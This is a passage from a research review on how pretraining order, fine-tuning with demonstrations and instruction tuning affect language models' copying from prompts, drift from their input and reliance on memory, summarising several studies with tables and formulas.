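Model developers usually fill a training sequence with random documents. In *In-Context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) put related documents next to each other instead. They found each document's ten nearest neighbours by meaning, then traced a path that visited every document once, moving each time to the most similar unvisited neighbour. They cut this stream into sequences of 8,192 tokens and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. The method changes pretraining itself rather than adding an intermediate stage, but its aim is similar.

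| Test | Random order | Related documents together |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 32 demonstrations | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| Reading comprehension, 2 demonstrations | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, no passages | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| NQ-Swap | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| MemoTrap | 48.4 | 56.2 |

(The classification averages leave out one of the seven datasets, reviews from Amazon. With it, they are 70.1 and 74.9.)

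These scores are more relevant to ignored input than the averages from the four-task training. The new order helped the model when the prompt contained passages, but not when it had to answer from memory. In NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, the prompt conflicts with what a model has learned, so a model that relies on memory tends to fail. The gains there suggest the model followed its prompt more closely. These tests don't measure whether the model confused one part of the prompt with another, as when a model answers "Oliver".

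Near-duplicate documents cancelled the benefit of ordering the training documents. Shi and colleagues measured a perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) of 8.3 with the near-duplicates left in and 7.3 with them removed, compared with 8.2 for random order. They suspect that the model was merely copying from the preceding document when near-duplicates were left in. PICL's filter would tend to keep near-duplicate pairs.

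Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to practice at reading across documents. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, found a simpler possible cause. (This is not the group behind *Calibrate Before Use*.) They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 150 billion tokens, and for one model they blocked attention between documents, so that it never practised reading across them. These are the averages for sequences of 2,048 tokens:

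| Training sequences | Few-shot classification | Reading tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 63.5 | 30.3 |
| Documents from the same source | 65.0 | 30.9 |
| Similar documents | 70.9 | 32.4 |
| Attention blocked between documents | 70.5 | 32.5 |

Blocking attention did about as well as grouping similar documents. With sequences four times as long, blocking attention did better in classification, at 71.2 against 69.5. In reading, the printed average is higher for grouping similar documents, at 34.5 against 33.2, but the six scores behind the 34.5 average only 32.7. Much of the benefit of grouping similar documents may therefore come from removing unrelated text that distracts the model.

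Zhao and colleagues also measured the distraction by joining two unrelated documents and recording how much attention went to the first while the model read the second. After 256 tokens of the second document, models trained without blocking still gave 45% to 52% of their attention to the first. Of these models, the one trained on similar documents gave it the least. A few-shot prompt has the same structure, since the passages in the demonstrations are usually unrelated to the one the model needs for its answer. This much attention to unrelated text gives a model the opportunity to copy from it, though it doesn't prove that the text affected the answer.

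More recent studies have created related text artificially. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite each web document up to 32 times, then trained models with 300 million parameters on the results. Shuffling the rewrites among other documents raised average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by 5% over training on the real documents alone. Joining each document's rewrites into one long text raised it by 6%, and inserting generated explanations between parts of the original raised it by 9%. Joining the rewrites therefore added only about one point over shuffling them, and the tests involved no free writing.

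Gains from synthetic data can also disappear when the models being compared are trained with the same amount of computation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which examines training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining, reports gains when the synthetic stage was added to the usual training, but none when it replaced part of the natural text. The next-token control in the four-task study therefore matters, even though Chen and colleagues describe it as only an approximate match in computation.

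### Why a higher average need not mean less drift or copying

The larger model's score for answer generation rose from 32.5 to 37.5, over 200 answers. If each answer simply counted as right or wrong, that would be 65 correct answers before the training and 75 after it. Here are two invented ways of arriving at the same scores:

| | Correct | Copied from a demonstration | Wrong in another way | Score |
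|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 | 30 | 105 | 32.5 |
| After, first case | 75 | 20 | 105 | 37.5 |
| After, second case | 75 | 40 | 85 | 37.5 |

The published scores are equally consistent with both cases. In the first, copying fell by a third, which accounts for the whole improvement. In the second, copying rose by a third, but the model made fewer misreadings or other errors.

ROUGE-L can even give drifted text a high score, as with the invented question about the Harlow mill. The pretrained model's real question about the Embassy scores 50, well above its average of 40.9 for question generation. Extra training could therefore raise the average just by making a model start more questions with "How long did".

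A model's average benchmark score can also stay about the same when its copying mechanism changes. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added copying exercises to the pretraining of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens written twice in a row, and the exercises gradually became less frequent during training. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text. At 0.5 billion parameters, the average over 14 few-shot benchmarks was 23.9 with the exercises and 23.6 without them.

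## Training experiments that measure copying directly

A benchmark average can rise while copying becomes more common, so testing Chen and colleagues' claim requires comparing the outputs or output probabilities of models that differ only in their training. Several studies since 2023 have done this, but they test the idea behind the claim rather than the 2022 models, because none used the four self-supervised tasks.

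### Translation after training with and without demonstrations

In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate between English and five other languages. They trained one version of each model on single sentences and their translations, and another with zero to five randomly chosen demonstrations before each sentence, much as in MetaICL.

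Both versions could translate without demonstrations. The researchers then added five demonstrations to the prompt and counted a translation as collapsed if its BLEU score fell from above 30 without them to below 3 with them. Since the model could translate the same sentence well without demonstrations, they must have caused the failure. The table shows how many translations in every 10,000 collapsed.

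| Text | 7B, trained without demonstrations | 7B, trained with them | 13B, trained without | 13B, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical | 109 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Legal | 270 | 5 | 48 | 15 |
| About COVID-19 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Customer-service chat | 180 | 23 | 51 | 0 |

On legal text, the smaller model's rate fell from about one in 37 to one in 2,000. Alves and colleagues read the collapsed translations and found that the models trained without demonstrations often copied the source sentence or a demonstration from the prompt. The models trained with demonstrations no longer did, though they still occasionally collapsed in other ways.

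One source sentence is about Chinese people and other Asians in Britain and the United States reporting more racist abuse. The 7B model trained without demonstrations translated it well into Portuguese when the prompt had no demonstrations. With five demonstrations in the prompt, it instead produced a sentence about holidays being extended in all of Turkmenistan's secondary schools. That sentence probably came from a demonstration, but the published example doesn't include the demonstrations, so it could also be drift.

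The measure catches only total failures. A translation that was right except for one name taken from a demonstration would normally score far above 3. The table also has no rate for the original LLaMA models, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training reduced copying. The models trained without demonstrations had not been trained on the layout of the five-example prompts, which may explain some of their failures. Prompt layout also mattered in Chen and colleagues' SuperGLUE tests.

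Training with demonstrations did more to stop them from harming the models' translations than to make them helpful. When the smaller model had been trained without demonstrations, adding five lowered its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by an average of 0.6 points across nine tests with specialised text. When it had been trained with demonstrations, adding five raised the score by only 0.15 points.

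### Random, similar and contrasting demonstrations

Malu and colleagues, in *Contrast Matters*, attribute this weak response to the way researchers choose demonstrations for training. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English, using 50,000 sentence pairs for each language and up to five demonstrations per prompt. The loss covered only the final translation. They compared three ways of choosing the demonstrations:

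- **Random:** any sentences from the training data.
- **Similar:** the sentences that a word-matching search ranked closest to the task input.
- **Contrasting:** random demonstrations in half of the prompts, similar ones in a quarter, and one related sentence among random ones in the rest. In about a tenth of the random and similar prompts, a paraphrase of the task input, with the correct translation beside it, replaced one of the demonstrations.

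When a prompt contains a paraphrase, the model can answer correctly by copying, but only from the matching demonstration. Chen and colleagues' classification task similarly rewards a model for finding the passage that matches the current one and repeating its label.

The tests covered four models in German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil, with one general and one specialised test set per language, making 32 settings. In almost all of them, models trained with random demonstrations scored about the same however closely the demonstrations resembled the task input. When the prompt contained a close match, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations, which did worse than the models before fine-tuning.

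Models trained with similar demonstrations, however, did better as the demonstrations became more relevant, but in most settings they were the weakest of the fine-tuned models when nothing in the prompt resembled the task input. Models trained with contrasting demonstrations were among the best when the prompt included close matches and remained competitive when it did not.

The difference depends on having enough data to find similar sentences. When Malu and colleagues trained models to turn questions into database queries, they had few examples to choose from, so the demonstrations chosen for similarity were often little better than random ones. These models did not show the weakness with unrelated demonstrations.

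### Probes for knowledge, context and copying

Malu and colleagues measured three quantities during training to see what the models were learning. Let x be the task input, ŷ the model's translation with demonstrations, and ŷ₀ its translation without them. The function s measures the similarity of two translations, and K measures the similarity of two inputs.

The probe for knowledge in the weights is the average of s(ŷ, ŷ₀) when the demonstrations are random. It is high when unrelated demonstrations make little difference to the translation. The score does not measure whether the translation is right, so a model that wrote the same sentence for every input would get the highest score.

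The probe for use of context puts a paraphrase of the task input in the prompt, together with the correct translation. It then compares the output with every demonstrated translation yⱼ, giving more weight to those whose inputs xⱼ resemble the task input:

$$\text{context score}=\frac{\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,s(\hat y,y_j)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}$$

Suppose the paraphrase has a K of 0.8 and two unrelated sentences each have a K of 0.1. A model that repeats the paraphrase's translation scores about 0.8, and one that repeats an unrelated translation scores about 0.1. The measure is again imperfect, because a model that translates well without looking at the demonstrations will also write something close to the correct translation.

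For the blind-copy probe, the researchers shuffle the translations so that none is beside its own source sentence. The invented prompt below has three demonstrations, and its task input is "The museum opens at nine."

| Demonstrated input | Its real translation | Translation shown in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| The bus is late. | Der Bus hat Verspätung. | Das Museum öffnet um neun. |
| Nine is when the museum opens. | Das Museum öffnet um neun. | Meine Schwester wohnt in Bonn. |
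| My sister lives in Bonn. | Meine Schwester wohnt in Bonn. | Der Bus hat Verspätung. |

If a model copies from the demonstration whose input is most similar to the task input, it will output the translation now paired with the museum paraphrase, "Meine Schwester wohnt in Bonn." This translation is wrong, but the model has used the task input to choose it. If the model outputs "Der Bus hat Verspätung", it has copied without using the input. The copy score is the output's highest BLEU score against any demonstrated translation except the one paired with the paraphrase. It is therefore close to 0 for the sentence about the sister and 100 for the sentence about the bus.

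It is also 100 for the correct translation, "Das Museum öffnet um neun". The correct translation is always somewhere in the shuffled prompt and never beside the paraphrase, so the probe counts it as a copy. A model will therefore get some credit for copying if it translates well from its own knowledge, or if it recognises the right German sentence in the wrong place, which is hardly blind copying. Leaving the correct translation out of the comparison would fix this.

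During training with random demonstrations, the knowledge score rose and both the context score and the copy score fell. Training with similar demonstrations preserved the use of context, but knowledge developed less and the copy score stayed higher than with the other methods. Training with contrasting demonstrations kept the context score steady or raised it, while the copy score fell and the knowledge score ended only slightly below where it did with random demonstrations.

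The flaw in the copy score probably doesn't explain the fall under random training. Better translation from the weights should have raised the score, so real copying must have fallen enough to outweigh that effect. The flaw is harder to rule out as an explanation for the models trained with similar demonstrations, which may have become good at finding the correct translation in the prompt. Malu and colleagues call the rise in copying mild and treat the shuffled prompt as a stress test, because ordinary prompts don't have all their translations in the wrong places.

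Blind copying can happen in ordinary prompts. A Qwen model trained with similar demonstrations had to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian. One of its five random demonstrations was "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose," and the model output that demonstration's Lithuanian translation word for word. A Llama model asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil copied a demonstration about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison.

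In both cases, the model trained with contrasting demonstrations translated the actual task input. Its Tamil sentence was still partly wrong because it turned the Study Group into journalists, but this was a misreading rather than copying. The researchers don't report how often either model copied in ordinary prompts, so these two cases, like Chen and colleagues' four pairs, show only that copying occurs.

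Chen and colleagues also joined training examples at random. If their models responded as Malu and colleagues' did, the extra training would have made them less likely to copy an unrelated name such as "Oliver", but also less able to benefit from a relevant demonstration. The comparison is limited because Malu and colleagues trained each model on a single task, which it could learn without demonstrations. The labels in Chen and colleagues' classification task changed, so a model needed demonstrations to learn it.

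### Practice with definitions

Yang and colleagues tested what kind of text makes a model stop preferring a copied answer. They measured this preference as P(copy) on their made-up-word test. They started from a checkpoint of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, after 2.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They then trained it on another billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text in some runs.

The most effective replacement was a set of synthetic documents. Each one contained definitions of some word endings, examples of those endings combined on invented words, and then questions calling for further combinations, with answers. After 50 million tokens of training, only about 1.5 million of them from the synthetic documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero, and the model wrote the correct new form on 56% of prompts. By the end of training, it was correct on 99.4% of prompts and had not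 become measurably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Training on natural passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect. P(copy) stayed near 0.84 and the model wrote the correct form on only 1.3% of prompts, the same as after training on unchanged text. Using passages whose terms were missing from a reference vocabulary didn't help, nor did adding a dictionary-style definition at the start of passages. This is probably because a model can predict most of the words in such a passage without using the definition, whereas the answers in the synthetic documents depend on it.

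This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to leave the input tokens out of the loss, which made their models practise producing answers. But the synthetic documents had almost the same form as the test. Both defined endings and then asked for combinations, though with different words, endings and templates. The result shows that a small amount of practice can change what a model does with a particular kind of prompt, but not that the model will use prompts in general better.

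Another experiment, with the smaller SmolLM2-360M, tested whether the model needed practice at building new combinations of endings. In one set of documents, every requested combination already appeared on another word, so the model could copy both endings from the right example. After a billion tokens, two runs trained on these documents wrote the correct new form on 65% and 77% of test prompts. Runs trained on documents where the requested combinations were unseen reached 71% and 84%. Most of the benefit came from practice at finding the relevant information, which copying could also provide if the model copied from the right place.

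### Suppressing copying

In another experiment with SmolLM2-360M, Yang and colleagues penalised attention to the source of the copied answer in ten heads that favoured that answer. The heads' attention to the copied ending fell from more than 0.3 to less than 0.01, but P(copy) settled at about 0.56, and the model never wrote the correct new form.

A lower P(copy) can therefore mean only that copying has become less likely, without the correct output becoming more likely. The same could happen in a passage task. If extra training made "Agnes Pell" less probable in the library prompt without making "Daniel Voss" more probable, the model would make fewer copying errors but would be no better at reading the passage.

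Şahin and colleagues found a different drawback in the model they had pretrained without a reward for copying. It did worse than the ordinary model on tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as choosing "pen" from the list "pen cloud window". Of the tasks with a statistically significant difference, it did worse on all but one. Answering the library question also requires copying, though from the passage and not from a demonstration, so reducing copying in general could make the answer worse.

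### Training against text written without the input

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, trained models more directly against ignored input. They worked on summarising texts and describing tables in words, with no demonstrations in the prompt. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the human-written examples.
2. For each input in the other half, generate a corrupted output. At every token, choose at random between the fine-tuned model, which can see the input, and the original model, which can't.
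3. Train the fine-tuned model to prefer the human-written output y to the corrupted output y⁻.

The corrupted text is fluent and partly about the input, but it contains details that the original model made up. It is a kind of artificial semantic drift. The loss for the third step is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p_0(y\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid c)}{p_0(y^-\mid c)}\right)$$

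where c is the input, p₀ the model before this step and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the training separates the two outputs. The loss falls as the correct output becomes more probable relative to the corrupted one.

Corruption worked best when 40% to 60% of the tokens came from the model without the input. With too little corruption, the two outputs were so alike that training made both less probable, and the model began to repeat itself. With too much, they were so easy to tell apart that the model learned almost nothing.

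Five people compared two models' descriptions of 125 Wikipedia tables and judged which was more faithful to the table. They preferred the new model's description in 50 cases and an ordinarily fine-tuned model's in 19, with 56 ties. A gap that wide would be very unlikely if the models were equally faithful. This is stronger evidence than most automatic scores in this field, because the judges considered only whether the text agreed with its input.

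The news summary scores again show why ROUGE-L is a poor guide. For Llama 2 7B, ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6, while AlignScore, a trained model's rating of how well the article supports the summary, rose from 56.3 to 65.1. Duong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stopped adding irrelevant material. The model may also have started copying more of the article's wording, which would be faithful but could make a worse summary. Measuring how much of each summary came word for word from its article would distinguish the two effects.

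The method is only partly self-supervised, because a program creates the corrupted outputs but people wrote the correct ones. The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on the same kind of text, so the main results don't show whether training a model to follow a table would also make it follow a passage more closely.

### How far the gains carry over

The translation models applied what they learned in training to legal and medical text, but the task was still translation. Training on Yang and colleagues' synthetic documents also had some effect beyond the practised examples. SmolLM2-360M improved on versions of the test that used short codes or real Quechua nouns, although the Quechua result met the researchers' criterion only after they corrected a scoring error.

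The researchers trained small sets of added weights for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same documents. All five then wrote the correct made-up form on at least 91% of prompts, but this success did not carry over to other tasks that require combining rules. On SCAN, a test of turning simple commands into sequences of actions, OLMo-2-7B lost between 17 and 22 points. One version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points on SCAN, though it gained 12 on another test of combining operations.

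More varied training exercises helped in a different way. Yang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite real documents as exercises, each with a definition of a label, name or rule followed by a question about it. In one exercise, California is renamed Wisconsin and the question is what California's new name is. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with the same model trained on the original documents.

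Both models then classified texts using made-up labels, whose meaning they could learn only from the demonstrations. The exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on TREC (a dataset of questions sorted by type), by 17.2 points on encyclopedia entries and by 3.7 points on questions from Yahoo. None of these datasets was in the exercises, but some exercises showed short passages with invented labels such as "VENTRIX", a format very close to that of the tests.

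The exercises did not change P(copy) on the made-up-word test, and the model still almost never wrote the correct new form. Results on other tasks were mixed. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points on bAbI-1, which asks simple questions about facts in a short text, and by 2.7 points on CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships. The fall on bAbI-1 suggests that practice with definitions may not improve reading in general.

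*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models trained on arbitrary labels became better at following demonstrations with reversed labels, such as "negative" on favourable reviews, even though the training included no reversed labels. The two skills are closely related, because both require the model to take a label's meaning from the prompt instead of from memory.

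Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, report the widest transfer. They trained models that could already follow instructions on 10,000 synthetic questions, each with a passage that GPT-4o had written around a fact from a public database. Some passages contained false facts, so the model could not answer those questions correctly from memory. They used reinforcement learning, which has the model write several answers and makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

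In early experiments, the score depended only on whether a short answer was correct. The models learned to copy spans from the passage and lost the ability to write longer answers. Similarly, the smaller 2022 model got worse at writing questions after a lot of practice with phrases and labels. Si and colleagues solved the problem by asking for a long answer as well as a short one. They then replaced the passage with the model's own long answer and rewarded that answer if the model could still find the correct short one.

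With this change, Llama 3 8B's overall score rose by 22.6% on 11 tasks, including summarising and simplifying text, which it had not been trained to do. The baseline, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, transferred much less well. It raised exact-match accuracy from 49.2 to 65.1 on one set of questions about passages with false facts, but lowered it from 44.8 to 21.0 on questions with retrieved passages.

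These studies suggest that practice at restoring words and phrases should have helped Chen and colleagues' models most when the answer was a phrase from a passage, and their larger model's writing scores did rise most in those cases. There is less reason to expect this practice to produce better questions.

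## Instruction tuning and the models in use now

Few people now use a purely pretrained model. Developers normally add instruction tuning, which is further training on requests with answers that people or other models wrote or rated. This gives the model practice with instructions, which the four self-supervised tasks of 2022 did not, so one would expect its outputs to stray from the input less often.

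### An early count of made-up content

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively. Unlike next-token prediction, ranking compares whole outputs, so an answer about the wrong passage should rank below one about the right passage.

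Contractors evaluated the result by reading outputs for prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. Some prompts were for "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. The contractors found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's.

This is good evidence that instruction tuning reduces drift, because people judged realistic outputs and the two models have the same architecture and pretraining. The size of the effect is less certain. Many of the test prompts came from customers of early InstructGPT models and were probably worded for a model that follows instructions. The count may also miss copying errors. For example, "Agnes Pell" is in the library prompt, so a rater who treats the whole prompt as the input would not mark the name as made up.

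### A rise and then a fall during tuning

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public instruction datasets. They tested the models repeatedly during tuning, with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. One test used altered biographies of 500 real people, and another used 400 questions about invented world events. The third, MemoTrap, asks for a familiar phrase with a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". A response counted as following the prompt if it contained the answer the prompt called for.

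When Llama 2 7B was tuned on the TULU dataset, its score for invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in tuning and then declined. Across the tests, reliance on the prompt rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while the average score on ordinary benchmarks, which included questions about true passages, kept rising. The same rise and fall occurred with the other models and datasets, and telling the model to prefer the passage did not prevent the fall.

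The tuned Llama model thus ended slightly above its pretrained level. Part of the early rise may only reflect learning the prompt layout, since the researchers used the instruction format from the start. The later fall is harder to explain that way, because the model had already learned the layout by then.

Goyal and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and the Alpaca dataset to test several possible causes of the model's declining reliance on its input. Removing the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not stop the model from relying less on passages about capitals, so it had not simply memorised the relevant facts. Keeping only the 30% or so of examples that came with a passage or other input did not help either. But when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without that input, the decline almost disappeared.

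Their explanation is that some training passages repeat what a model already knows. For a correct answer with probability p and score z, the training pull on the score is

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=1-p$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model at first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 when the answer is only in the passage and 0.60 when the model already knows the fact. The pulls are 0.90 and 0.40, so the first kind of example dominates and the model learns to attend to passages. Later the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.80, with pulls of 0.05 and 0.20. The familiar facts then dominate, and the model can improve on them by relying on its memory. Goyal and colleagues prove that, in a model with one layer and one attention head and for a suitable learning rate, attention moves towards the passage and then back. Attention to the passage also rose and fell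 in Llama, but they do not claim that this caused the change in its answers.

The remedies had drawbacks. Adding passages with false facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved the biography score but not the MemoTrap score, and lowered accuracy on ordinary passage questions from 76% to 62%. Adding such passages equal to only 1% of TULU had little effect. Another remedy, changing only the weights that determine where attention goes, helped with invented events but not with biographies or phrases.

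None of this applies directly to the library prompt, because the model has no stored answer to it. But in a real task, a passage may give the name of a company's new director, and a model that relies on memory would name the old one.

### A fault linked to the chat format

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction tuning can make models worse at retrieving information from their input, even when the input does not conflict with what they have memorized. They compared eight pretrained models from five families, ranging from 7 to 27 billion parameters, to the instruction-tuned versions released by the same developers. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model to retrieve it. The score was the share of the sentence's keywords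 that appeared in the first 100 tokens of the answer, averaged over 400 tests.

Most of the tuned models made more errors than the pretrained ones. Much of this gap disappeared when the researchers removed the chat template, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 92.1% with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned model could still find the sentence, but the template made it less likely to.

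With the template, the models gave less attention to the user's text and more to the beginning of their own answer. Wang and colleagues think the models learned this from conversations that a model can answer from memory. To test the idea, the researchers multiplied attention to everything except the user's text by a number below 1, then rescaled the total. If the user's text had half the attention, a factor of 0.5 would raise its share to two thirds. The method raised the 13B model's score only to 93.8%, even with the best factor chosen on the same test. It also slightly lowered scores on passage questions that required arithmetic or counting.

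Attention is an imperfect predictor of errors. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also attended less to the user's text when the template was used, but they made no errors on texts below 4,000 tokens.

The second remedy changed the training data. Using a small tuned model, the researchers flagged training requests whose answers drew heavily on the user's text, between 10% and 23% of each dataset. They added a special token to those requests during tuning, and later to every test prompt. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, where the last column is GPT-4's rating of general answers out of 10:

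| Tuning data | Hidden sentence, ordinary → with token | Passage questions (SQuAD) | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 34% → 70% | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| UltraChat | 99% → 97% | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| WizardLM | 74% → 93% | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.8 → 6.2 |

The token raised the SQuAD score in every test across three models and three datasets, by an average of 1.6 points. But the choice of dataset mattered more than the token for finding the hidden sentence. With ordinary tuning, the same model found 34% of the keywords after ShareGPT and 99% after UltraChat, in texts of the same maximum length. The effect of instruction tuning on how a model uses its input therefore depends on the dataset.

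### A false sentence and a false passage

In newer models, the result depends a lot on how the input is worded. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on several hundred false claims. In one condition, the prompt only stated the claim, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In the other, a short passage added that he was a professional drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model's answer followed the prompt.

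| Model | One sentence, pretrained → tuned | Passage, pretrained → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100.0% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

A tuned model that rejects a bare claim about Messi may be right to do so, since the claim is false and unsupported. When a passage supported the claim, all three tuned models followed the prompt at least 87% of the time. The passage also repeated the false answer, and repetition alone can make a model more likely to give that answer, so the gain may not come only from the more convincing text.

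The same attention heads influenced the choice before and after tuning. Suppressing five of them in the pretrained models reduced how often the models followed a one-sentence claim by 31 to 83 percentage points. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing heads act rather than building a new mechanism. This agrees with the chat-template result, where the tuned models had kept an ability but used it less.

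The change sometimes goes the other way. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that pretrained models were generally at least as likely as tuned ones to accept a contradictory belief in the prompt. But the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with such beliefs 18.1% more often than its pretrained version.

The mix of training data could explain some of these differences. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) reports that models tuned on examples with supplied text stayed closer to such text and relied less on memory. Too much of this training can do harm. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that tuning Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on tasks that depend on a passage improved faithfulness but lowered scores for following instructions by 37.9%. The scores still fell when the answers were of similar length. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*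 (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tuned with more supporting text did better when a test prompt contained such text, but generally worse when it was missing or wrong.

Most deployed models also go through reinforcement learning, and its separate effect on how they use evidence is less clear. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes that none of the most closely related earlier studies of agents facing conflicting evidence compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

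### Larger models and drift in compressed text

*When Less is More* (2026) reports that larger models preserve a text less accurately in context compression, a way of shortening long prompts. One model, the compressor, turns a text into a smaller number of internal vectors, and a second model, the decoder, tries to reproduce the text from them. The researchers trained compressors from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, to shorten texts by a factor of 4, 16 or 64. The main tests used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder.

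They tested for drift with questions about details that a loose paraphrase can change, such as who did what to whom. If "Alice hit Bob" comes back as "Bob hit Alice", the text is fluent and on the right subject but reverses the event. A separate test looked for "knowledge overwriting", in which a familiar fact replaces an unusual one from the source, so that a white strawberry becomes red. These are some of the results for texts shortened by a factor of 4:

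| Compressor | Word overlap with the source (BLEU) | Drift questions correct | Overwriting questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.95 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.94 | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.97 | 69% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 64% | 71% |

The largest compressors had the best word overlap but the worst answers. The pattern also held with Qwen decoders, including one with 32 billion parameters, so a weak decoder is not the main cause. The larger compressors left the decoder less certain of the next word, and greater uncertainty was associated with more drift.

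The two kinds of score are hard to reconcile. A BLEU score of 0.97 means the reproduced text is almost word for word the same as the source, so copying errors are unlikely to have spoiled 31% or 36% of the answers. The texts in the question tests may have been harder to reproduce than those used for BLEU, or part of the loss may have come from the answering step. Running both tests on the same texts would settle this.

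The study is relevant to systems that compress prompts before answering. When the researchers compressed only the demonstrations on five reasoning tasks, average accuracy was 65.2% with the 0.6B compressor and 60.9% with the 32B one, compared with 70.4% with the original demonstrations and 50.0% with none. The study does not show that larger models drift more in ordinary prompting, where a model can attend to every token of the passage instead of rebuilding it from a few vectors.

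### Copying by current models

Recent commercial models can still fail to copy their input when asked to. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings made of two symbols and to convert lists of measurements into Python lists. All three made errors on a substantial fraction of the inputs, even though the inputs were well within the length the models can process. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

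The researchers chose repetitive strings on purpose. In a further test, they built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models copy much as an induction head does, and so lose their place when many stretches of the text look alike. A long table of nearly identical records might cause this problem, though the library passage would not.

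*Pigeonholing* (2026) measures something closer to copying from a demonstration. The researchers gave models five programming problems, with 50 attempts at each, and counted the answers that matched a particular human solution. The table combines the results for all five problems.

| Model | Solution not in the prompt | Solution in five turns of conversation | User suggests the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
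| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 85% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 16% | 25% |

The prompt had a strong effect on Claude 4.6 and GPT-4.1. But most of the individual results were either 0 or 50 out of 50, so five other problems could have produced very different averages. The supplied solution was also for the same problem, so reusing it is reasonable if it works. A test for copying errors would supply the solution to a different problem.

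For text tasks, the evidence on content leaking from demonstrations is thinner:

- **Translation:** *Contrast Matters* shows that a model can copy an unrelated translation after fine-tuning with demonstrations, but gives no rate for ordinary prompts.
- **Summaries:** In *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026), ChatGPT scored best on one of three datasets with a single demonstration. The researchers suggest that the content of further demonstrations biased its output, but they give no count of copied material.
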